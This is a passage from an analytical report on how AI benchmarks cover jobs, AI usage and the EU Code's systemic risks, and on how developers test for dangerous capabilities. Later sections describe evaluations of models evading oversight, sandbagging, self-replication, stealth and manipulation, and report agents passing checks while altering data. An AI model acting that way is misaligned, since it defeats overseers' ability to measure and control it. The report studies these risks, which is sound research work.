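Much of the neglected work happens on a computer, so agents could plausibly do it. To estimate how much, the researchers had a language model label each duty in O\*NET as digital or physical. By this measure, management is 88% digital, architecture and engineering 71%, and legal work 70%. Legal work gets the fewest labels of the three, but it is a small field, so management is the larger omission. Weighting jobs by pay as well as numbers widens the gap for management, because managers earn more than most workers.

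The ratios for small fields are less reliable than the one for computing. Legal work's 0.3% share is roughly 58 labels, so if just 1% of the 8,622 computing labels belonged under legal work instead, the legal count would more than double. Even then, legal work would have less than 1% of the labels, and computing would still dominate. The results for manual jobs are even less reliable, since the study includes only two benchmarks of physical work. Robotics tests often concern basic movements such as grasping, which don't correspond to any particular job.

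The skills list shows a similar imbalance. The two heavily tested skills are "working with computers", which has 6,840 labels, and "getting information". Wang and colleagues estimate each skill's share of employment by weighting every occupation's workforce by how important the skill is to the job. This gives 2.4% for working with computers and 3.1% for getting information. Any single skill's share will look small because 41 skills split 100%, an average of 2.4% each, so these figures do not mean the two skills are rare at work.

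Skills with no benchmark tasks at all, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, are better evidence of neglect. Interacting with others is one of the four main headings and part of most jobs, yet benchmarks test it very little.

### Comparing benchmarks with what people use AI for

Employment data show where people work, which may differ from where they want help from AI. Many restaurant workers, for example, have little use for a browser agent. Comparing benchmarks with AI usage data instead gives considerably different results.

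Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations and API requests from one week in February. Developers use the API to build Claude into their own software. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its website. Management tasks had grown from 3% to 5% since November. In a later report from June, Anthropic (2026) put computing at roughly 30% of Claude usage and management at 4% of sessions. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or opening a file) through the API.

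| Reference distribution | Computing: share | Computing: ratio | Management: share | Management: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US employment, May 2025 | 3.4% | 13 | 7.2% | 0.2 |
| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 | 35% | 1.3 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Claude usage, June 2026 report | about 30% | 1.5 | 4% | 0.35 |
| Agents' tool calls through the API | nearly 50% | 0.9 | – | – |

When benchmarks are compared with Claude usage, most of their excess of computing tasks disappears. Compared with agents' tool calls, which most closely match what agent benchmarks test, benchmarks slightly under-represent computing. But that result depends on counting actions rather than finished jobs, which gives coding more weight because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests. Software development is also a narrower category than computer and mathematical work.

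Management remains under-represented by every measure in the table, though less severely. The usage figures may understate the need for tests of management. Managers made up 23% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users, yet only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. Many respondents named judgement and management as things AI cannot do. Managers seem to use Claude mainly for other parts of their work, perhaps because it is not yet good enough at managing.

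People use ChatGPT differently from Claude. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* describes a study of 1.5 million queries in which programming was a relatively small share of use. Even at work, people asked for help with writing much more often than with code. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that creating written and visual materials was still the most common work use in the first quarter, although its share was falling. Compared with how people use ChatGPT, benchmarks focus far too much on computing.

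Both ChatGPT sources cover only individuals' free and paid accounts, not business accounts. The 2026 data also leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, has the same exclusions and warns that they probably make business and technical uses look rarer than they are. Claude's figures probably make such uses look more common than they are, since its early users were highly technical. The true share for computing therefore probably lies between the two companies' figures, but neither company's data can show where.

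Usage data also show needs that an agent benchmark would miss even if it matched the labour market perfectly. Writing is spread across nearly every office job, so it has no job family in O\*NET. Personal use falls outside any labour-market comparison, but it made up 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February and more than 70% of ChatGPT messages in the study ITPro describes. Claude's users turn to it more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice at weekends.

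### What use leaves out

People use AI most where it already works. If developers improve their models on coding benchmarks and programmers then adopt them, the usage data will appear to justify the focus on coding. People will seldom use AI in a field where models fail, so the same data will appear to show little need for tests in that field.

*Who Delegates to AI?* tries to measure delegation from skill files, which show a firmer commitment to handing work to AI than a chat does. A skill file contains written instructions for how an agent should do a recurring job. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) collected these files from public GitHub projects and had 887,568 after removing duplicates, unusable files and files unrelated to work. They measured how closely the files resembled nearly 18,000 duties in O\*NET, and scored 748 occupations on how much of their work people had built agents to do.

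The scores matched estimates of what AI can technically do more closely than they matched records of what people discuss with chatbots. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, better-paid ones had higher scores, but among those that require a master's degree or more, better-paid ones had lower scores. This may be because some of that highly paid work is hard to specify in advance or because the professionals who do it choose not to automate it, but Lee and colleagues could not tell which. People who publish agent instructions on GitHub are unusually technical, so this measure may share the bias towards computing.

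Asking workers what help they want avoids some of these problems. In a medical study that Ott and colleagues cite, for example, Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues catalogued 450 datasets for clinical and biomedical language processing and compared them with the tasks that medical practitioners in an earlier survey most wanted to automate. Few of the datasets were directly relevant to clinical practice, and there were no benchmarks for documentation and administrative work that takes up much of clinicians' time.

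Health-related documentation was among the fastest-growing workplace uses of ChatGPT in early 2026, according to OpenAI. Clinicians' wishes were a better guide to this later demand than the supply of benchmarks, but this is only one case. Workers' preferences are also an imperfect guide, because people may be reluctant to hand over tasks that their pay depends on, and their employers may make the decision for them.

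### Does skill at coding carry over?

One argument for the emphasis on coding is that software is a general tool. An agent that writes good code can analyse a budget, search a thousand contracts or automate a filing system, so progress in coding should benefit the rest of the economy. Wang and colleagues accept that this is possible.

There is good evidence that people outside software jobs want this kind of help. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) analysed more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from people in eight groups of occupations. Engineering tasks, such as troubleshooting a computer application, made up 7.4% of messages from the seven groups outside software. With generic tasks like writing emails excluded, the share was 28% among designers and 20–22% among finance and customer-service staff.

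This supports testing computer skills more than their 3.4% share of employment would suggest. But it does not show that a model that codes well will also negotiate or manage well. Marketing tasks made up 8.9% of messages from people in other occupations, a larger share than engineering tasks did, and 61.5% of all messages were generic. People in many jobs outside engineering ask for coding help, but it is a small part of what they ask for.

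Wang and colleagues' analysis of how agents perform provides more direct evidence. They broke records of agents' actions into meaningful steps, so that a series of clicks might become "adjust title fonts and sizes". A task's complexity is its number of these steps. An agent's autonomy level is the greatest complexity at which it still reaches a chosen success rate:

autonomy level = largest k for which success rate on tasks with k steps ≥ threshold

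An agent that succeeds on 90% of two-step tasks, 75% of four-step tasks and 50% of eight-step tasks has an autonomy level of 4 if the success threshold is 70%. To check whether the number of steps reflects a task's complexity, a language model compared pairs of tasks, and it judged the one with more steps harder in 82.6% of cases.

Agents did best at self-contained activities, such as reasoning and producing output. They struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. These differences should have been smaller if coding skill carried over fully. Even in software engineering, success fell sharply as tasks became more complex. Design was an exception, because agents worked more autonomously there than its share of benchmark tasks would suggest.

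These records come from different agents on different benchmarks, so some of the variation may reflect the tests. Outside computing, business and office work, most fields had hardly any tasks with more than six steps. It is unclear whether coding skill carries over to long, difficult work in law or architecture, partly because agent benchmarks contain so little of that work.

### Tests built from paid work

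Two newer benchmarks are based on work that people are paid to do. GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, tests models on the kind of work professionals deliver in various industries. Experts compare the models' output with a human professional's. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 complete projects from freelance platforms, including product design, graphic design and game development, along with examples of successful human work.

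GDPval's 220 tasks cover 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%) and 24 of the 41 skills (58.5%) in Wang and colleagues' lists. No other benchmark in the study covers more of either list, though GAIA covers as many job families. WorkArena has 16,833 tasks but covers only 26.1% of the job families and 22.0% of the skills. The study mapped just nine of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those nine cover 21.7% of the job families and 17.1% of the skills, and the full set could well cover more.

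Benchmarks based on paid work can still cover few kinds of work or measure each one imprecisely. SWE-Lancer also uses freelance jobs, but they are all in software engineering, and it covers only 8.7% of job families. GDPval is broader, but if its 220 tasks were spread evenly over 11 job families, each would have 20. A score near 50% on 20 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. GDPval can therefore support a general statement about office work, but it is much less informative about any one profession.

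GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave very different impressions of AI when they launched in 2025. On GDPval, experts rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, as equal to or better than that of human professionals (Hua, Na and colleagues, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, 2026). On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent, made by the company Manus, earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% (Tech Brew, 2025). Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.9% and GPT-5 earned 0.8%. Agents submitted empty or corrupt files and left out parts of what the client had asked for.

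These scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence of what models can do now. They still help show whether coding ability carries over to other work, because the best models at that time were solving about three-quarters of SWE-bench Verified. GDPval suggests that much of their ability extended to other office work, but the Remote Labor Index suggests that it did not extend to finishing a whole design or media project. These projects differ from coding tasks in subject, length, file formats and visual demands, and the low score does not show which of these differences caused it.

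Realistic tasks can still be scored unrealistically. Hua and colleagues found that in each of three workplace benchmarks, the checks covered less than the tasks required. In the software benchmark APEX-SWE, they examined all 25 public tasks of one type and found 13 in which a system could alter or invent data and still pass every test.

One of these tasks is to write a script that uploads a list of users to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded names with the original list. When the researchers added a test that does, three altered scripts that had passed the original six failed it. The original score therefore doesn't show an employer that an agent can be trusted with records.

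Hua and colleagues consider some omissions acceptable. In a GDPval task about managing grants, the score does not cover final sign-off and archiving, but the task does not require them. The score is a valid measure of the document the model produces, though not of a grant manager's whole job.

### Broader tests and repeated tries

Wang and colleagues propose three principles for designing better benchmarks. The first is coverage, which means that new benchmarks should concentrate on neglected fields with a lot of digital work, such as management and law, or sample widely across the economy. They should also include more interaction with other people. The usage data support this advice for management, but the case for moving effort away from coding depends on whose users one counts.

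The second principle is realism. In the sample, 77.1% of tasks involve more than one job family, but only 8.5% involve more than three, and 27% require only a single skill. Automatically generated tasks tend to be the simplest. Wang and colleagues prefer tasks written by people. When tasks must be generated, they suggest starting from combinations of skills that occur in real jobs.

Their third principle is to score the steps of a task as well as its outcome. When only the outcome is scored, two agents that fail the same task both get zero, even if one made a mistake at the start and the other at the end. Writing intermediate checks by hand is expensive, so the researchers suggest recording people doing the task and deriving the checks from the recordings.

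None of these principles covers consistency, which matters once a system does the same job every day. A single try at each task does not show how often a system would succeed if it repeated the task. A system with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would succeed five times in a row 86% of the time and ten times in a row 74% of the time. An agent that has to read a screen correctly at every step of a long task faces a similar problem, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

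## Do the most widely used benchmarks test dangerous capabilities?

Jobs and usage data show where AI is useful, but they reveal little about where it could do serious harm. To test for serious harm, researchers need a list of dangers, such as the one in the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models and reduce the risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission it means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance in other ways. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter explain that they assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

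### The Code's four risks

Every company that signs the safety chapter has to assess four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: a model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
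- Harmful manipulation: a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

An appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other possible sources of such risks, such as how many people use a model and how the company releases it. Benchmarks can measure capabilities and propensities, but not the number of users.

Prandi and colleagues compared benchmarks with a list of 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that differs slightly from the one in the final Code. Their list combines misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values into one item, and it omits the capacity to cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

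According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Code's negotiators disagreed about whether to concentrate on extreme societal risks or to give equal weight to others, such as violations of fundamental rights. They mostly chose to concentrate on the extreme risks. Risks to fundamental rights are one of the Code's five broad types of risk, but the four named risks cover them only briefly, under manipulation. If discrimination had been a fifth named risk, the same benchmarks would have covered one named risk very well, because more than a quarter of their questions are about bias.

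### What the questions are about

The six benchmarks in the study were MMLU, the bias test BBQ, the reasoning test Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose labels had best matched the experts', labelled all 194,955 questions.

| Category | Type | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Propensity | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | Propensity | 56,249 |
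| Unreliable performance | Propensity | 36,258 |
| Processing images, sound and other media | Capability | 9,502 |
| Using capabilities harmfully | Propensity | 1,857 |
| Long-term planning | Capability | 851 |
| Misalignment | Propensity | 813 |
| Manipulation, persuasion and deception | Capability | 642 |
| Offensive hacking | Capability | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Capability | 17 |
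| Power-seeking | Propensity | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | Capability | 11 |
| Autonomy | Capability | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Capability | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | Capability | 0 |
| AI research and development | Capability | 0 |

The table leaves out a few mid-sized categories. The propensities for collusion and conflict among AI systems also have no questions. The paper's totals vary slightly (one breakdown gives 106,680 for hallucination), but not enough to affect its conclusions.

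Some of the larger categories contain few questions that test what their names suggest. The best-covered capability is processing different media, but most of its questions come from MMLU, which contains only text. A geometry question that describes a diagram in words counts as a test of handling images. Without this category, only 2,194 capability labels remain across nearly 195,000 questions.

Coverage of bias is more genuine, but 96.4% of it comes from BBQ, which covers nine protected characteristics from a mostly Western perspective. The 11 self-reasoning questions all come from TruthfulQA and test whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. They don't test whether a model can tell that someone is evaluating it, a more worrying ability that the Code also includes under self-reasoning.

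The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which of the four risks, so Prandi and colleagues worked out plausible routes to each kind of harm and added up the questions in the categories involved. The last column below counts only the capabilities closest to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions, by the study's sum | Share of all questions | Questions on the closest capabilities |
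|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 16 |

The 88.2% for manipulation is the least reliable figure in the study. It includes every question on hallucination and bias, but a model that gets a history question wrong is not strategically distorting a population's beliefs. The sum also counts a question twice if it has two of the relevant labels. Prandi and colleagues may be right that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping, but only 642 questions concern the ability to persuade or deceive.

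The study's percentages also overstate how much the benchmarks cover the other three risks. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 are about misalignment, and most of those are exam questions on ethical theory from MMLU. A model can answer such questions correctly and still resist being shut down. The other 31 questions cover power-seeking (15), self-reasoning (11) and autonomy (5). For chemical, biological and similar threats, more than half of the total comes from the "harmful use" label, which the classifier seems to have attached in bulk to questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

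### Training questions and missing tests

The corpus includes many questions that nobody uses to test models. MMLU's public dataset has 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions, 285 worked examples and 99,842 auxiliary training questions, which its creators collected from older exam datasets. These add up to 115,700, the study's figure for MMLU, so the researchers almost certainly labelled the training questions along with the rest. The same seems to have happened with CommonsenseQA, whose 9,741 training questions and 1,221 validation questions add up to the study's 10,962. If so, 109,583 of the corpus's 194,955 questions, or 56%, are training material.

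Without the auxiliary file, bias would be the largest category instead of hallucination. MMLU could contribute at most 15,858 questions on hallucination instead of 88,648, which would reduce the hallucination total to about 34,000 at most, while bias would have at least 54,000. The file affects the study's average across benchmarks less, because MMLU counts for only a sixth of that average.

Removing the training questions would not fill any gaps and might widen some. MMLU supplied 29 of the 31 hacking questions and 16 of the 17 on chemical, biological and similar threats, and some of these may come from the auxiliary file.

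The study's choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Prandi and colleagues checked documents from five developers. All five used MMLU and four used Big Bench Hard, but BBQ, TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA each appeared in only two developers' documents. The study left out the SecureBio test, although it also appeared in two developers' documents and is far closer to the Code's concerns than CommonsenseQA. The paper doesn't explain why, but SecureBio's questions may not have been available to label.

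The researchers left out coding benchmarks because they considered them technical measures with little direct relevance to safety. But OpenAI had used SWE-bench Verified as evidence about its models' autonomy, one of the dangers it tracks. Repairing ordinary software requires some of the skills that AI research does. If the researchers had included SWE-bench, they would probably have counted more than five questions on autonomy, and they might have counted some on AI research instead of none.

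### What the zeros show

According to Prandi and colleagues, the three capabilities with no questions would still have none even if the classifier made many mistakes, though a single missed question would be enough to change a zero. On the expert sample, the classifier found 76% of the capability labels the experts had assigned. If it did equally well on rare categories and there were five questions on evading oversight, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of missing all five. Nobody has checked how well it does on rare categories, because the sample probably contained no such questions.

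The format of the tests is a better reason to believe the zeros. All six consist mainly of questions with a fixed correct answer. Such questions can test whether a model knows how monitoring software works, but to learn whether it can get past a monitor, testers have to give it a task, tools and a monitor.

The zeros therefore support only the conclusion that high scores on these exams and bias tests provide almost no direct evidence about loss of control. Other evaluations do test for it. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations from specialist organisations, but argue that these do little for public accountability.

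Researchers who start from safety benchmarks instead of general ones find relevant material for all four of the Code's risks. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts 1,188 items from 19 safety benchmarks under these risks and reports results for 18 models. It tests each item in its original form, in reworded versions with the same intent, and in more elaborate scenarios where the model acts as an agent. The collection is about 0.6% the size of Prandi and colleagues' corpus, so adding it to that corpus would hardly change the shares.

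The Code also does not require companies to use public benchmarks. Its examples of suitable evaluations include red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. The Code does require open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody expected. A company could therefore comply without any standard benchmark results, although outsiders would then find it harder to compare its model with others.

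### Could a general score stand in for a missing test?

The missing questions would matter less if existing scores could predict how a model would do on them. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If this is also true of dangerous skills, a model's average score on ordinary tests already roughly predicts how good it is at hacking or biology, and a separate benchmark would add little.

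To measure how far scores move together, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted average of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In the simplest case, where every pair of k benchmarks has the same positive correlation r, the calculation is:

share of variation explained = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

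One component explains 90% of the variation in scores on five benchmarks if every pair has a correlation of 0.875. It still explains 20% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated, so even a modest share needs to be compared with the share expected by chance.

Early results suggested that language models have several abilities. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors, which roughly corresponded to comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) analysed 77 models from 21 families that had not been trained to follow instructions. The first component it found was general, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

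Later studies found a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and a comparison with random data did not support a second. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks, and it cites an earlier analysis of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac (2024) that put the figure at 66%. In tests of human intelligence, the general factor typically explains 40–60%.

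The 90% comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and code, so the figures from the larger samples deserve more weight. The comparison with people also makes the general factor in models look stronger than it should, because collections of models often mix small, old systems with large, new ones. A sample of people that included both young children and adults would also have a very strong general factor.

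Treating a component as an ability has another problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that principal component analysis summarises the scores but, unlike a model with latent factors, provides no testable explanation of what produced them. A fairer test is to use some benchmarks to predict results on another. In the paper's demanding version, the statistical model is given the lowest 80% of scores on a held-out benchmark and must predict the highest 20%. Regulators face a similar problem because they want to know about the next, stronger model. But even this test requires scores on the held-out benchmark, which don't exist for a capability that nobody tests.

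Safety research has also raised a problem with the argument from correlated scores. In 2024 Ren and colleagues used the word "safetywashing" for presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. According to Prandi and colleagues' summary of the research, general capability and scale often explain high scores on safety benchmarks better than any deliberate safety feature does. If so, the general score can replace some safety benchmarks because they mostly measured general capability. That is a reason to drop or redesign those benchmarks, but the general score still doesn't show whether a model is safe in the ways they failed to measure.

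### Propensities, specialised skills and sudden jumps

A general score is least useful for measuring propensities, or what a model tends to do. It may help predict whether a model could deceive its overseers, but it cannot show whether the model would try. Two versions of a model, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, can have the same underlying abilities but behave differently because of differences in training or safeguards. Good scores failed to reveal the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

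A correlation with general ability can mislead when the desirable range of a propensity, such as risk-taking, is in the middle. Suppose weak models are too timid as advisers, middling ones are about right and strong ones are too reckless. The correlation between general ability and good advice could then be near zero, even though ability and risk-taking rise together. Adding more exam questions would not solve this, because they would measure general ability more precisely, not risk-taking.

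A general score predicts specialised skills only roughly. If it explains 75% of the variation on a test, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5 times the spread between models. Suppose scores on a hacking test have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Predictions would then have a standard error of about 10 points, and a 95% margin of roughly 20 points in either direction. That is only slightly more precise than testing a model on 17 hacking questions. This estimate also assumes that hacking follows the general factor as closely as ordinary benchmarks do.

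The prediction gets worse when all the models are strong. Most of the correlation in a large sample comes from differences between very weak and very strong models, but a regulator usually needs to compare a new leading model with the previous ones. If the leading models' general scores are a quarter as spread out as those of the whole sample, and the prediction errors stay the same size, the share of variance explained falls from 75% to about 16%.

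*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* contains a possible example of two skills that vary independently. Across six benchmarks, every pair of scores had a positive correlation, but the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, was just 0.04. A correlation that low would mean that one score does not help predict the other, but some pairs in this analysis may have had results from as few as five models. With five models, the 95% interval around 0.04 would run from about −0.87 to 0.89, which fits almost any relationship. HumanEval is also an old, easy test on which most strong models get nearly full marks, so its scores will not correlate well with anything.

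A more practical reason to expect dangerous skills to diverge from general ones is that developers try to make them diverge. The Code suggests filtering training data as one way to make a model safer. Removing detailed material on viruses might make a model much less useful for biological weapons while barely changing its average score. Extra training on hacking could also make a model more dangerous without obviously changing its exam results.

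Sudden jumps cause a different problem. Many dangerous activities require a long series of steps, and a small improvement at each step can make a large difference to the whole. For a task with 50 steps, all of which must succeed independently:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |

A benchmark that tested single steps would show a modest gain from 90% to 99%. Over the same period, agents tested on the complete task would go from almost always failing to succeeding more often than not. The rise would be less steep for agents that correct their own mistakes.

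Researchers can sometimes predict such a rise. *Observational Scaling Laws* relates the main components of models' scores to results on a further task by fitting a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. With a single general score, the equation is:

predicted success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × general score))

Here a sets where the rise begins and b sets how steep it is. The curve can represent a jump, but researchers have to estimate a and b from models that have already attempted the task. If every model so far has scored zero, they can conclude only that the rise has not started, and if nobody has run the test, they cannot tell whether it has.

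Partial tests help because they show progress earlier. The AI Security Institute has a separate group of tasks for "precursors", the skills a model would need before it could do something hazardous. A rising success rate on those tasks is a more specific warning than a rising exam average, but someone still has to decide in advance which skills the dangerous activity requires.

### Models behind the frontier

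The argument from general scores works best for models that are clearly weaker than one that has already been thoroughly tested. If an older model could not help with a cyberattack, a newer but less capable one probably cannot either, so repeating every expensive evaluation would be wasteful.

The Code uses this reasoning to let a company skip independent external evaluations for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A model qualifies under three conditions. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, there must be no known difference in design, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could make the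 new model materially riskier.

These conditions are stricter than a comparison of average scores, and the third covers propensities as well as skills. The conditions are of little use for a new model that surpasses all earlier ones, because it will usually score higher than any available reference.

The conditions also work less well for a capability that nobody tests. If no suitable benchmark measures the ability to evade oversight, companies cannot use the second condition to detect an increase in it. The third condition excludes only known differences, and a difference in an untested capability is likely to stay unknown. A company could therefore satisfy both conditions partly because the tests that might have revealed a problem do not exist. Under the Code, companies should allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but benchmarks cannot show how wide it needs to be for a capability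 that has no scores.

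## What do developers and governments test for danger?

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed testing for dangers that MMLU was not written to measure, such as a model helping to build a weapon or escaping its overseers. They proposed checking whether each powerful new model could cause extreme harm and whether it would tend to. They listed nine capabilities to test, including hacking, acquiring weapons, manipulating people, building other AI systems and spreading copies of itself. They wanted developers to use the results when deciding whether to continue training a model, whether to release it and how tightly to guard it.

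A year later, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried out part of this programme on the company's Gemini 1.0 models. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) covered persuasion and deception, hacking, self-copying, and models' reasoning about themselves. The team split some long tasks into milestones to measure how far a model got even when it failed the whole task. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. The results would be less reassuring for the best models of 2026, at least on hacking.

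### The risks in company frameworks

Developers have since written such tests into safety frameworks. In a framework, a company names the risks it watches for, sets the capability levels it would find worrying, and commits to precautions when a model reaches them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Google DeepMind calls its main levels "Critical Capability Levels". According to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF report*, the company sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then determining the minimum set of capabilities the model would need to do so. A model that reaches the level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections.

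The three leading American developers divide up the risks differently:

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2 | Tracked | Critical level |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Outside the CB thresholds | Research category | Critical level, shared with chemical and biological |
| Hacking | Tested; no formal threshold in July 2025 | Tracked | Critical level |
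| AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Critical level |
| Loss of control | A written argument that the risk is low | Research categories | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
| Manipulation | Tested, with tiers of risk | Removed in April 2025 | Critical level |

The OpenAI column follows OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the Google column follows version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Both companies were still using recognisable versions of these schemes in autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI rated a model "Critical", its framework's top level, and in its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind assessed the model against both critical and tracked levels. Anthropic's two CB thresholds cover help with known weapons (CB-1) and with novel ones (CB-2).

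Manipulation has moved in and out of these lists more than any other risk. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, listed persuasion as one of four tracked categories. OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 update, choosing to address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical level for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI must still assess manipulation under the EU's Code, which it has signed.

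OpenAI and Anthropic have also downgraded nuclear and radiological weapons, with less publicity. Both used to group them with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI now treats them as a research category, a risk it studies without formal levels. Of the four, Anthropic's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. This may be reasonable, because fissile material is much harder to get than advice on building a weapon. But the Code still names this risk, and two of the three companies have no formal level for it.

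OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring risks to be measurable is understandable, because a threshold that nobody can test is no use in a release decision. But it also means that a lack of tests can keep a serious risk off the list, which gives the company less reason to develop them. Several parts of loss of control are in this position at OpenAI, whose research categories include autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

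Google DeepMind, by contrast, has made its approach to misalignment more formal. In November 2025 it described that approach as exploratory, but version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework has a named level for stealth and situational awareness, the abilities a model would need to act against its developers without being caught.

Developers can also change a threshold without renaming the category. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for AI research and novel weapons since the previous report. Models that stayed below a threshold in different years may therefore have met different standards.

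### What the tests ask of a model

Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons began as questions and have moved towards supervised projects. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) listed four biology tests for OpenAI: long-form questions about biological risk, virology problems with images, open-ended questions on laboratory protocols, and a test of practical know-how that rarely appears in textbooks. These tests measure knowledge, and a model that does well on all four may still be unable to guide a real project. Developers therefore also run trials in which people work with the model for hours or days and specialists grade the results.

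The standard test of hacking ability is "capture the flag". Testers hide a string of text in a deliberately flawed system, and the model has to break in and find it. Finding the string proves success, so nobody has to judge the quality of an answer. These exercises are usually smaller and more self-contained than a real network, so some tests use a range, a simulated network with several machines, and others, such as Anthropic's Firefox test, use real software with known flaws.

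The concern about AI research is that a model could speed up the development of its successors until people can no longer follow it. METR, a non-profit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own, uses a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The agent gets a working program and has to make it faster. The score is objective and the work resembles part of what AI researchers do, but the competition doesn't test whether the agent can judge which projects are worth doing.

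Loss-of-control tests mostly measure whether a model can do something forbidden without getting caught, as in SHADE-Arena. Others measure whether it could acquire money and computers and keep copies of itself running. These tests measure only what a model can do. To learn whether it would try, testers watch its behaviour in scenarios that tempt it to misbehave, or look for troubling conduct in its ordinary work.

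To test for manipulation, Anthropic runs simulated influence campaigns on a version of the model with reduced safety training, because a refusal would not show what the model can do. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable on this test than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

### From a score to a release decision

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a test result changing a release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. Under the framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

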